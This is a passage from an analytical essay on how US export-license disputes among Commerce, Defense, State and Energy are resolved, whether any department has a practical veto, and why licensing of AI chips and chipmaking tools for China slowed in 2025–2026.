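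In the third example, Defense, State and Energy all recommend denial, and only Commerce favors approval. The Operating Committee presumably hears such cases, because Kim describes its chair as deciding on the recommendations of four agencies, including Commerce. On a strict reading, though, this might not count as a dispute, because a case goes to the committee when "the reviewing agencies are not in agreement," and here all three agree.

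If Commerce supports a license and Defense, State and Energy all object, the chair of the Operating Committee may still approve it. Any of the three can then appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP), which will deny the license 3–1. The commerce secretary can call a meeting of the Export Administration Review Board, where Commerce will lose 3–1 again, and can then write to the president as head of the dissenting department. If the chair instead denies the license, Commerce has no clear right to appeal to ACEP, but the secretary can refer the case to the Board for advice.

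Commerce has an advantage at the first level if the chair tends to share its view, but loses it once the other three departments are willing to appeal. If the departments split 2–2, the chair's ruling can stand. Whether the right to keep appealing effectively gives Defense a veto is a separate question.

### When the first level decides by vote

For a few technologies, the Operating Committee itself can decide by majority vote. *Executive Order 13020* (1996) created this exception by amending Clinton's order of the previous year. The exception covers commercial communication satellites and the technology for the "hot section" of civilian jet engines, where fuel burns and drives the turbine. The government was then moving these goods from the US Munitions List, which is for military items, to Commerce's list of dual-use goods. The chair announces the majority decision, and any department that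 disagrees can appeal to ACEP as usual.

Congress added a third category in 2018, in section 1763 of ECRA. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the section allows the committee to decide by majority vote on matters relating to hot sections, commercial communication satellites, and "emerging or foundational technology."

Section 1758 of ECRA, which Lutnick cited to Anthropic as section 4817 of the U.S. Code, covers only emerging and foundational technologies that the government has formally identified. AI chips may sound like an emerging technology and chipmaking tools like a foundational one, but that isn't enough for the section to cover them. Section 1763 uses the same terms without defining them or referring to section 1758, but the natural reading is that it means the same technologies. Kim seems to have read it this way. She wrote in 2021 that it was hard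 to predict how many such cases would reach the committees until the government had made more progress on identifying the technologies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had identified 46 technologies under section 1758 by the end of September 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. The report's examples from that year are four marine toxins that could be used in biological weapons. It discusses the October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking separately and does not attribute them to section 1758. BIS's report for 2025 describes continuing work to identify critical technologies but names no new ones.

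The House of Representatives' *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (2026), McCormick's bill from March 2026, also suggests that AI chips and chipmaking tools do not already come under section 1763. The bill would extend majority voting to matters relating to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It would make less difference to the most contested exports to China if section 1763 already covered these goods. This is weaker evidence than the annual reports, because the bill would also cover every other kind of controlled good.

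AI chips and chipmaking machines as a class therefore probably fall outside the exception, so the chair alone decides disputes about them. Specific chip design software or production know-how could still fall under it if BIS has identified that item under section 1758.

Even when a technology qualifies, the committee "may" vote under section 1763 but does not have to. McCormick told the House that the chair typically rules without calling a vote, but Kim wrote that decisions on emerging and foundational technologies "would be by vote." Neither account is enough to establish what the committee usually does. Kim was describing the rule soon after its introduction, when few such cases had come up, and McCormick was arguing for a bill to require votes.

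A vote would matter most in the third hypothetical dispute, where Defense, State and Energy would win at the first level, on day 53, without having to appeal. It would help little in a 2–2 split, because neither section 1763 nor the 1996 order has a rule for breaking a tie on the Operating Committee.

### Where the committees came from

The committees are much older than the controls on AI chips. The secretary of commerce created ACEP on October 5, 1950, under the Export Control Act of 1949, to replace an earlier arrangement for consulting other departments. A cabinet-level review board followed in 1961. In June 1970 President Nixon replaced it with the Export Administration Review Board, whose original members were the secretaries of Commerce, State and Defense.

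By 1971 ACEP had 11 member departments and agencies, including Agriculture, Treasury, NASA and the CIA. The Operating Committee already existed, but its chair could normally only make a recommendation. If any member objected, the assistant secretary of commerce generally had to refer the matter to ACEP. ACEP then advised the commerce secretary, who could send the dispute to the Review Board if the disagreement continued.

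Clinton's 1995 order made the chair's ruling final unless an appointee signs an appeal within five days, so a department that still objects now has to appeal. The order also provided that ACEP and the Board would decide appeals by majority vote. Clinton issued it under emergency powers after the Export Administration Act expired in August 1994. He told Congress that he wanted to make licensing more efficient and transparent for exporters while protecting national security.

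Executive Orders 13020, 13026 and 13117 later amended the 1995 order, according to the text of the EAR on CustomsMobile. Under the same regulations, ACEP also hears appeals, on the same timetable as for licenses, over which foreign companies qualify as "validated end-users," a status that BIS grants to trusted buyers.

### How often cases climb

Traditionally, about 1 percent of applications reached the Operating Committee, and Kim estimated that 5 to 10 percent of those went on to ACEP. Cases rarely reached the Review Board. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025. If these percentages still held, about 300 would have gone to the Operating Committee, and 15 to 30 of those to ACEP.

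These figures are rough, and there is little to check them against. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *2022 annual report* and its 2023 report each include a section on escalated applications. The 2025 report has no such section, although it covers processing times, penalties and criminal convictions in some detail.

In the House debate, McCormick said that "nonconsensus" decisions by the Operating Committee had increased by 60 percent over fiscal years 2017 through 2019. He then mistakenly restated this as the committee ignoring everyone else's objections 60 percent of the time. An increase from 10 such decisions to 16 would be 60 percent, whatever the total number of cases, so his figure is compatible with Kim's claim that the vast majority of decisions were unanimous.

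Kim's 1 percent is also an average over every kind of export, and it almost certainly understates how often departments dispute chip licenses. In January 2024 Eileen Albanese, who directed the BIS office responsible for national security controls, said that disputes had overwhelmed the Operating Committee since BIS updated its chip rules in October 2023. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving 'Many' Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024), she attributed the disagreements over chips and chipmaking tools to the complexity of the new rules, which the other departments had needed time to understand. She said the committee was "never designed to handle a large quantity of cases in dispute."

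## Veto: whether one department can block or force a license

A department has a formal veto if its objection alone is enough to stop a license. It has a practical veto if its objection makes approval so slow or expensive that the exporter gives up on the sale. The written rules give Defense, State and Energy no formal veto, but they do less to prevent a practical one.

Defense can't block a sale by itself. To overturn the chair's approval, it would need the support of two of the other three departments at the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP). State also can't force through a sale that the other three are willing to appeal.

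In practice, one department's objection doesn't always block a license, and the objector isn't always Defense. The Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) described one case in its 90-day review of BIS. An exporter wanted to send controlled technology to a Chinese company that Commerce had put on the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign parties, over abuses in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued for approval because the technology had no connection to the reason for the listing. State had concerns about the company receiving it at all. BIS approved the license, although the review standard was a presumption of denial.

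### How far one objection can slow a license

One department's objection can delay a license decision by up to two weeks at the Operating Committee and longer on appeal. The delay at the Committee takes the department little effort, since its reviewers only have to recommend denial, but its leaders have to sign any appeals. Defense could therefore hold up a chip sale for a long time only if its leaders cared enough about that sale to keep appealing.

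Licenses for China take longer than licenses for other countries. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary of commerce in charge of licensing, told Congress that they took an average of about 90 days in 2022, compared with 43 days for everywhere else (Kendler 2023, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). In 2023, the averages were 92 and 31 days (Kendler 2024, a second statement with the same title). She attributed the long waits to careful review. These averages don't show whether one department's doubts caused the delays.

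Eileen Albanese of BIS acknowledged that a flood of disputes after the October 2023 chip rules had delayed licenses, according to Export Compliance Daily. She also said BIS had resolved most of the issues and expected faster decisions. Objections can therefore slow many chip licenses at once, at least while the rules are new, but this does not show that Defense or any other department could stop a particular sale by holding out alone.

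Commerce can delay a license without objecting to it or winning support on a committee. In Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, published after the Iran war began in February 2026, more than 20 people familiar with BIS said its work had slowed because top officials had tightened their control over individual licenses and because the bureau had lost nearly 20 percent of its rulemaking and licensing staff. Timura and Toussaint (2026) wrote in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trumps BIS Shake Up* that processing times had already reached their highest level in more than 30 years. On this evidence, Commerce is closer to having a practical veto than Defense is.

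### Commerce's advantages

Commerce runs the whole process, which gives it powers that the other departments lack.

Commerce supplies the chairs of both lower committees. The Operating Committee chair matters far more, because that chair's ruling stands if an appeal ends in a tie, while the ACEP chair has only one vote. If the Operating Committee chair is as neutral as Kim says the position requires, Commerce gains little from filling it. Staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee doubted that the chair was neutral. They pointed out that Commerce is both the chair and a member, and worried that it was using the chair's ruling to override everyone else.

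Commerce also controls the file, and GAO found that reviewers at the other departments can't readily see everything BIS knows about a buyer. This probably affects who wins disputes, because the chair is supposed to decide on the facts, and a Defense reviewer who hasn't seen the risk report on a Chinese company will struggle to support an objection with evidence.

Only BIS can issue a license, which is how it was able to drop conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on.

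BIS's last advantage is that it decides how the Export Administration Regulations classify a product, and so whether the seller needs to apply for a license at all. It has to ask certain officials at other departments for input, but people familiar with the process told the House committee's staff that BIS routinely ignored it. The staff also found no way to appeal. By their figures, nearly 98 percent of 2020 exports to China of items on Commerce's control list went without a license, so the other departments had no application to review. This has mattered less for AI chips since October 2022, when BIS introduced controls on advanced graphics processors. Until then, they could go to China without a license.

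### The critics' argument

The best-known critic from inside the process is Steve Coonen, who spent nearly 14 years at the Defense office that reviews licenses and became its senior adviser on China. He resigned in 2021 in protest at what he called "willful blindness," according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Completely Failing' to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023). The House review, also called the McCaul report after the committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, makes many of the same points. It isn't independent support for Coonen, though, because it drew extensively on his work, according to WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*.

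Nobody disputes that the chair can overrule Defense, but the critics argue that Commerce uses this power to favor exporters. At a House hearing in May 2023, Coonen said BIS takes a "business-first view" and approves sales unless someone has specific evidence that the buyer will divert the goods. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023) also quoted Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, who called its licensing officials "pro-business" but said its enforcement officials took a harder line.

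The next premise is that appeals take considerable time and effort. The House committee's staff wrote that the paperwork is extensive. They argued that the five-day deadlines date from a time when applications were simpler, so a department may run out of time before finishing its analysis. The appointees who sign appeals also have limited time for individual licenses.

The critics infer from this that Defense stops objecting. Coonen (2023), in *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies*, attributed this to precedent. Once BIS has approved a technology for China, officials treat the approval as a reason to approve the next application for something similar. Companies then ask for something slightly more capable. A reviewer who knows that BIS approved a similar item last year has little reason to object. If so, losing one case could deter Defense from raising dozens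 of later objections.

The record therefore overstates how much the departments agree. If Defense reviewers recommend approval because they expect to lose a dispute, the record shows four departments in favor of a sale that Defense thinks is dangerous.

The inference about Defense giving up is the weakest part of this argument. It is plausible, and Coonen was in a position to see it happen, but the support for it is largely his own testimony. He also blames his own department. The author's note in *U.S. Technologies and the Emboldening of China* says he resigned over Defense's repeated failures to defend national security priorities, and in his testimony he complained that BIS removed Defense's conditions with "no push back from DoD leaders." Defense officials told GAO, however, that their leaders had raised the matter with BIS. If Defense's leaders simply didn't want to fight, Commerce's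 strength is only part of the problem, and giving Defense more votes would not help much.

Reviewers have also sometimes recommended denial just to see more of the file, which creates a bias in the other direction. Nobody has published an estimate of the size of either bias.

### Kim's reply

Kim wrote her Bass, Berry & Sims article partly to rebut the belief that Commerce routinely ignores Defense and issues licenses anyway. She wrote that the vast majority of recent decisions had followed unanimous recommendations, and that the chair had ruled against Defense only when the facts did not support Defense's recommendation or the case did not meet the regulatory requirements for a denial. She argued that officials who disliked such a result should get the rule changed.

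This is a reasonable account of how a tribunal should work. An exporter who meets the published standard should get a license, and a department shouldn't be able to apply a stricter one in private. But Kim made the rulings herself, so her claim that Defense lost only when it deserved to is not an independent assessment.

Her argument also works best where the rules are clear, and she acknowledged that the rules on Huawei and SMIC were not. In such cases, "the recommendation did not meet the requirements for a denial" can't be the whole explanation, because the departments were arguing about what the requirements were. Kevin Wolf, another former senior BIS official, told the May 2023 hearing that it used to be easier to tell commercial uses from military ones.

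The decision on a license depends heavily on who has to prove what. Kendler told the Senate that BIS applies a presumption of denial where there is evidence of a substantial risk of diversion. Coonen thinks this is backwards for China, because the evidence is so hard to obtain. He testified that US officials have 180 days after a shipment to China to request a check on how the buyer is using the goods, compared with up to five years elsewhere. Two officials who agree on everything in the file could still disagree about the license if one shares Coonen's view that being unable to verify the use is itself a reason to refuse, and the other shares Kim's view that a reviewer needs facts about the case.

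BIS writes the export control rules. Coonen testified that other departments can propose new controls, but that Commerce has to agree to any that the United States would impose on its own, and rarely does. A department that loses a license dispute to Commerce and is advised to seek a rule change therefore has to go back to Commerce. Large changes are still possible, since the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, which came more than a year after Coonen resigned, went in the direction he wanted.

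### What the Operating Committee's figures show

BIS gave the House committee figures for fiscal years 2017 through 2019, which all fall within Kim's time as chair. The figures cover every country and every kind of product.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications sent to the Operating Committee | 336 | 326 | 380 |
| Decisions without consensus | 112 | 121 | 179 |
| Approved without consensus | 66 | 66 | 123 |
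| Denied without consensus | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| Returned without consensus | not listed | 6 | 9 |
| Decisions that did not follow the majority | 18 | 19 | 23 |
| Cases appealed to ACEP | 17 | 26 | 18 |

(The outcomes for 2018 add up to 120, one short of the total.)

Kim's claim about unanimity fits the figures for these years poorly. Of 1,042 cases, 412, or about 40 percent, ended without consensus, and by 2019 the share was 47 percent. At most about three in five cases ended in agreement, which is a majority but not a vast one. Kim was referring to "recent years," so agreement may have become much more common in 2020 and 2021, although she also described those as years when new rules set off many disputes. Her estimate of how many cases went on to ACEP is closer to the figures, which give 6 percent.

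The evidence for the critics' main complaint isn't much stronger. The rulings with only one supporter that McCormick cited in the House come to 60 decisions in three years, or 15 percent of those made without consensus and 6 percent of all cases. The true number may be lower, because the 60 may include 2–2 splits, where no decision can follow a majority. In the other 352 contested decisions, the chair sided with most of the departments.

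Those 352 decisions are also the best evidence against a formal veto, because in each of them at least one department disagreed with the result and lost. The chair approved 255 contested applications over the three years and denied 141, so departments lost both when they opposed a license and when they supported one. Some of the 255 approvals may have involved a dispute over conditions rather than over whether to approve the sale.

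The figures on appeals are harder to interpret. The departments appealed 61 cases, about 15 percent of the number decided without consensus. They have the most reason to appeal when the chair rules against a majority, since they would then probably win at ACEP. If they had always done so, these cases would account for nearly all the appeals, because 60 decisions went against the majority. So either some overruled majorities let the decision stand, or departments that had lost to a majority almost never appealed. The first would support the critics, who say that appeals are too burdensome. The second would be consistent with departments not bothering with appeals they expect to lose. In 2019 contested decisions rose by nearly half while appeals fell from 26 to 18. Departments seem to have been discouraged from appealing, but this is only one year of data.

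The figures don't identify which department dissented, so they can't be used to work out how often the chair ruled against Defense. They also don't include the number of cases that involved China. If Commerce usually wanted approval and Defense usually wanted denial, the 141 denials would mean that Defense won about a third of the time. But that may not have been the usual split, since Defense sided with Commerce against State in the Xinjiang case.

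### Why approval rates can't settle the matter

Critics more often cite the share of applications for China that BIS approves. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Approves Nearly All Tech Exports to China, Data Shows* (2022) put it at 94 percent for 2020 and 88 percent for 2021, though the method of compiling the data changed between those years. Coonen testified in 2023 that it was over 91 percent, close to the rate for US allies. Kendler, however, said the government had denied or returned about 26 percent of 5,064 applications for China in 2022 and about 30 percent of 4,494 in 2023, which means roughly 74 and 70 percent were neither denied nor returned.

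Much of the difference comes from applications that BIS returned without action. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, approves 70, denies 5 and returns 25. The approval rate is 93 percent (70 of 75) if the returned applications are left out and 70 percent if they are counted. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calculated that including returned applications lowers the rate for China by 20 percentage points. Neither rate is obviously right, because BIS may return an application over a paperwork mistake, but the goods don't ship in the meantime.

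Commerce defends the high approval rate mainly by arguing that companies screen themselves. Kendler said that companies generally don't waste money applying for licenses they expect BIS to refuse, and noted that applications for China had fallen by 26.2 percent between 2021 and 2022. Coonen called this a red herring. He wrote that of course nobody applies to export a "moon-based death laser," but that companies do test the limits of what BIS will approve, and that some had told Defense officials it was the government's job to say no.

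Both are partly right. The license standard does affect who applies, as BIS's own forecast for H200-class chips implied. The fall in applications is weaker evidence, because demand may have fallen too. Self-selection makes the approval rate a poor measure of how strict the government is, since a very lax regime and a very strict one that everyone understood could both approve nearly everything they received. But it doesn't show that the approved sales were safe.

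The denial rate for companies on the Entity List has the same problem and a second one. The House committee's staff found it alarming that BIS had denied only 8 percent of applications involving listed Chinese companies from January through March 2022. Responding to licensing data the committee had released, BIS (2023) said that most of the licenses covered low-technology goods, and that some approvals were for deals in which the listed company would receive only some or none of the items. A license may be required even when the listed company has only a minor part in the transaction.

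Counting applications also ignores their size. In July 2024, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported on licensing data showing that BIS had approved most applications for China-based companies. The 1,293 it denied, revoked or returned were worth $545 billion. That is more than three times total US exports to China in 2022, so it can't measure lost sales. Companies evidently apply to ship far more than they go on to sell.

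The approval rate also misses disagreements that end in conditions or withdrawals. If Defense objects to a sale of 10,000 chips and then accepts 2,000 with limits on their use, the result counts as an approval, although Defense got most of what it wanted. It still counts as an approval if BIS later drops the limits. An exporter who hears that Defense is unhappy may also withdraw the application, which would be a veto in practice but would not count as a denial.

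An approval rate doesn't show which departments objected. A 90 percent rate could mean that every department supported the approvals, or that BIS granted them over Defense's objections. BIS said in its 2023 statement that it had approved every license in the data after an interagency process that included Defense, State and Energy. Those departments may have taken part without agreeing to every approval.

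A better test would compare each department's first recommendation with the final decision on licenses for chips going to China. The departments already enter their recommendations in USXPORTS, so the government could presumably produce the totals without naming any company. The totals would show how often the final decision goes against Defense's recommendation, but they would miss the objections that, if Coonen is right, Defense reviewers no longer bother to make.

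## Delay: how an application can be stopped without a decision

A long delay can stop a sale just as a denial would, because a license is only useful while the buyer still wants the goods. If BIS leaves an application for chipmaking tools pending for a year, the Chinese factory will probably buy from someone else.

Delay is also easier than denial. To deny a license, officials must send an intent-to-deny letter, and the company can appeal the denial. They can delay a license without writing anything. A delayed application doesn't appear among the year's denials, and the other departments can't appeal until Commerce makes a decision.

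### Who can delay an application

Defense, State and Energy can delay an application by asking for missing information, which lawfully pauses the time limit, or by recommending denial and then appealing. BIS told GAO that sending cases to dispute resolution contributes to longer processing times. But each of these steps has a deadline, and a department that doesn't respond within 30 days loses its chance to object unless Commerce decides to wait.

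Commerce has more options.

| Form of delay | Who can use it | Position under the 90-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing information | A reviewing department, within 10 days of referral | Permitted; the count pauses |
| Recommending denial, then appealing | A reviewing department | Permitted; the deadlines for each step fit within the 90 days |
| Registering an application slowly | BIS | Evades the rule, because the count has not started |
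| Postponing referral | BIS | Breaks the nine-day limit unless a lawful pause applies |
| Leaving a committee unconvened or a case without a ruling | Commerce, which supplies the chairs of the two lower committees | Breaks the committee's own deadline, then the 90-day limit |
| Returning an application without action | BIS | Permitted for a serious flaw, but a new filing starts again at day zero |
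| Leaving an agreed license unissued | BIS and its political leaders | Breaks the rule once the 90 days run out |

BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal 2023 and denied 2 percent, so it seems to have returned about 13 percent without a decision, or six times as many as it denied. Many of the returned applications probably had real flaws, but an exporter whose application comes back after 80 days has still lost that time.

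An overdue application goes to the White House only if a department appeals, although the 90-day rule in section 750.4 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications*, reads as if this happens automatically. Without an appeal, the application stays pending and does not count as approved.

Exporters' groups often call the 90 days a statutory limit, and so does BIS, but the number comes from Clinton's order and the EAR.

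An applicant can do little when the limit passes. Without a denial, it has no decision to appeal, and license appeals are decided by the under secretary who runs BIS, the same bureau that is holding the application. The applicant can't sue under Clinton's order, and section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts Commerce's work under ECRA from the judicial-review provisions that companies normally use to make a slow agency act.

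Exporters facing delays are left with informal routes. When chip companies complained about delays, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary since March 2025, told them to call him to have a license approved, according to sources for Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), reprinted by Transport Topics. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, several firms reported hiring law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. Small exporters are less likely to have such contacts or be able to pay for them.

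### The 2025 hold

Around February 5, 2025, about two weeks into President Trump's second term, BIS stopped processing many new applications. Licensing officers told attorneys at the law firm Buchanan of instructions to "hold without action" everything filed after that date, according to the firm's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications*. BIS normally uses that status while it waits for information from an applicant. Part 750 does not list a policy review among the reasons for pausing the 90-day period, so the period should have kept running unless the applicants agreed to wait.

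BIS announced nothing, and exporters heard conflicting accounts. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) quoted trade lawyer Doug Jacobson as saying that the head of a BIS division had confirmed a freeze to one of his clients. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, told members that its sources knew of no formal hold. It said the acting under secretary, James Rockas, had asked to review licenses "to ensure policy alignment," and that licensing officers aware of the deadlines had put some applications on hold until work returned to normal. If so, career officials were using hold status to cope with a delay their superior had caused.

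Jacobson did not recall BIS ever freezing new applications so broadly, and Kevin Wolf, the former senior BIS official, knew of no precedent. Buchanan's lawyers heard that some urgent applications might still get through.

The hold also affected applications on which the departments had already agreed. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* describes a letter from a former senior export control official to every member of the Senate Banking Committee. The official wrote that staff were printing out applications with "a consensus decision on outcome" so that Rockas could decide them personally, and called this a direct violation of ECRA. The claim about printouts comes from one unnamed person, but three others confirmed that Rockas was leading a review of applications. The official said no senator had replied. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat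 on the subcommittee that oversees export controls, said he had been unaware of the pause, as did a spokesperson for Mark Warner, another committee member. BIS and Commerce did not respond to the outlet's questions.

The accusation about ECRA is hard to support from the law's text. ECRA calls for the appropriate departments to take part in licensing, and they did in these cases. The rules give the under secretary, who heads the bureau, no defined role in licensing apart from appeals, but they don't clearly forbid the under secretary from looking at an application before it goes out. If Rockas had denied a license that Defense, State and Energy all supported, any of them could have appealed. While he left it undecided, they had nothing to appeal, and the rule that the delay most clearly risked breaking was the 90-day limit.

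BIS partly lifted the hold at the end of February, around when its chief of staff, Robert Burkett, replaced Rockas as acting head. Export Compliance Daily checked applications in STELA, the bureau's online tracking portal, and found that BIS had since sent some of the held applications to the other departments and had approved at least one, with conditions, on February 25. Several lawyers believed that BIS was still holding more sensitive cases, such as those involving advanced technology for China.

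Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025) reported that the hold came back in late March. Kessler had taken over by then. Rockas, who left in April, had little influence after Kessler arrived, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Project 2025 Contributor No Longer With BIS as Deputy Undersecretary* (2025), so he can't have been the only reason for the hold.

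Commerce gave its fullest public explanation in June 2025, when BIS official Tim Mooney addressed an industry advisory committee. He said that a new administration looks at rules and licenses, and that applications were moving, though some were taking "a little bit longer." One committee member replied that they hadn't seen a license since January. Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said the process had "basically ground to a halt" over the previous six months. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* reported the exchange and noted that BIS had by then lifted and reimposed the pause several times.

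### How long licenses take

The only processing-time figures that cover every kind of export are BIS's own averages, which were 38 days in fiscal 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025. BIS has not published an average for 2026. Of the 24-day increase, 22 days came by 2024, under Biden, although critics usually compare 2023 with 2025 and blame the Trump administration for the difference. The disputes that followed the October 2023 chip rules may explain some of the increase in 2024, since BIS issued the rules just after fiscal 2023 ended.

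The average covers only applications that BIS finished processing, so the small rise in 2025 doesn't show that the hold was harmless. If BIS receives 100 applications in a year, decides 80 in 40 days each and leaves 20 undecided, the average for that year is 40 days. The other 20 raise the average only when BIS decides them, and they may never raise it by much if the companies give up first. BIS also didn't say whether it counts the days an application spends on hold.

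The number of applications processed is a better sign of a backlog. BIS processed about 30,500 in 2025, roughly a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number processed had fallen by about 25 percent in 2025, while a person who defended the bureau said that companies had filed 15 percent fewer applications. If both figures are right, for every 100 applications BIS received and processed in 2024, it received 85 in 2025 and processed 75, which left 10 more waiting.

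BIS and its defender also pointed to the 43-day government shutdown, which took up nearly 12 percent of the year and could account for much of that gap. But the shutdown came in the last quarter of 2025, long after the complaints had started.

Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters story from August 1, reported that thousands of applications were stalled. Staff said Kessler had told them to limit contact with companies and later wanted all meetings logged in a spreadsheet. They also had trouble getting his office's approval to attend meetings with other government agencies. That could matter a great deal for disputed licenses, because the departments are supposed to settle them in committee, but the story did not establish that the Operating Committee had stopped meeting.

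The delays extended beyond China. Jim Anzalone, a trade consultant in Florida, told Reuters that licenses for sensors, radars and sonar were running late for Latin America and elsewhere. Other licenses, especially for allied countries, were still being issued.

Bloomberg's most widely repeated figure is an average wait of 76 days in the first half of 2025, twice the 38 days of fiscal 2023. The Semiconductor Industry Association compiled the 76-day figure from its members, who include Intel, AMD and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. It covers exports of older chips and cutting-edge circuits to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, not AI chips bound for China. The 38-day average covered all goods and all exporters, so the comparison doesn't prove that waits for chips doubled.

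The person defending BIS told Bloomberg that chip sales to allies need a license only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If that is true, the association's sample consists mainly of difficult cases, which would make 76 days less surprising, though still a long wait for a license to sell to Canada.

### Surveys of exporters

CSIS surveyed exporters between January and March 2026 and received 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry. Fifty-six percent said their reviews averaged more than 180 days, and 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day limit. The 20 firms that named China as a primary market had a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the seven that did not. CSIS compared firms rather than individual licenses, so the 210-day figure may partly reflect reviews of sales to other countries.

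Several respondents said that applications for certain countries, mainly China, reached final approval and then waited for guidance from the bureau's leaders. This is the most specific evidence about where licenses get stuck, and it resembles the former official's account of the 2025 hold. CSIS could not check the respondents' claims. Three industry associations had distributed the survey, and CSIS warned that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

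In a July survey by the US-China Business Council, two-thirds of companies had had licenses pending for at least three months. Fifty-six percent said that comparable licenses used to take one to three months. The survey had 31 respondents, and only 20 or 21 companies answered some of the questions. With 20 answers, one company changes a percentage by five points. Zheng (2026) gives the background to the two-thirds finding in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*.

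The council is a Washington group that represents American companies doing business in China (Fortune, 2025). It has an interest in the result because faster licensing would help those companies sell more. Its president, Sean Stein, was one of the people who told Reuters about the delays in 2025, so the survey doesn't independently confirm that story. Some of the same chip companies may have answered both surveys. The results are good evidence that long waits are common among large exporters to China, but they can't show how common such waits are across all applications.

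Respondents to the council's survey trusted other departments more than Commerce to follow their procedures and timelines. Thirty percent believed that BIS did so to a great or moderate extent, while 47 percent believed this of other export control agencies, such as the Energy Department and the Defense office that reviews licenses. That fits the view that the problem lies in Commerce, but companies deal mostly with BIS and see little of the other departments' work, so they may blame BIS for some delays that began elsewhere.

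### Warren's questions

On July 29, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, sent a letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler to explain the delays. She wrote that applications for routine business were reportedly waiting indefinitely and that Commerce had lost about 20 percent of its staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She relied mostly on press reports and the bureau's published averages, and she compared those averages without mentioning the 60-day figure for 2024.

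Warren's questions may be more useful than her accusations. She asked whether BIS was refusing to process some applications, whether Kessler was reviewing applications himself, and how many applications BIS had received and processed. She also asked whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy were meeting regularly. If they weren't, a department could file an objection and never get a ruling. Her deadline for answers was August 12.

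### Why licensing slowed

A policy review is a good explanation for the hold in February 2025. BIS had new leaders, the hold applied to new applications of all kinds, and licensing officers told exporters about the review at the time. A review explains the delays in 2026 less well, because it should end with a policy that officials can apply, and a year later exporters were still telling CSIS that their applications were waiting for a policy.

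Staff losses would slow all licensing, including for sales to allies. Transport Topics reported that at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing had left. It also reported that 10 of the 12 most senior posts in the bureau's licensing and rulemaking arm had changed hands since the start of 2025. Respondents to the CSIS survey complained that BIS took a long time to assign an officer to an application and lacked staff who understood semiconductors. Both problems would be expected from these departures, but the departures can't explain why the average processing time had already reached 60 days in 2024, before they happened.

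The shortage may not ease soon. BIS received a 23 percent budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement. The November rule on overseas data centers, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), will probably bring in more applications. However, it exempts chips for American-owned companies in the five newly covered countries if the companies meet reporting requirements.

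Another possibility is that too many licenses need approval from senior officials. People familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that Lutnick often demanded the final say. Previous under secretaries had rarely weighed in on individual applications. BIS handles 30,500 applications a year, or about 120 each working day, so an official who spent four minutes on each would have no time for anything else. Kessler presumably doesn't read them all, and he has a computer system that lets him check and block licenses quickly. But he and Lutnick are both very busy, and any application one of them wants to examine has to wait until he has time.

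The bureau's defender called the account of Lutnick's role false. The defender acknowledged that the administration had exercised more control over the bureau's work, but denied that this had caused a backlog. A White House spokesman praised the bureau's "hands-on approach." Both sides therefore agree that political appointees are more involved than before, but disagree about whether this slows licensing.

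Some of the delay may be deliberate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said that it wants to approve fewer sales to restricted companies. According to BIS, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and SMIC, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that licenses had previously been "rubber-stamped." Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) reported that in May 2025 BIS was also suspending and revoking existing licenses for China, including for chip design software and civil aviation goods.

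A bureau with that policy could deny the applications instead, and sometimes it did. Anzalone had filed about two dozen applications to send chipmaking equipment to China, and after months of waiting he received four denials in one day. Leaving applications pending lets the government approve them later, for example as part of a trade deal. People familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that trade negotiations had led to reversed decisions and unclear directions for staff, which could cause the same long waits unintentionally.

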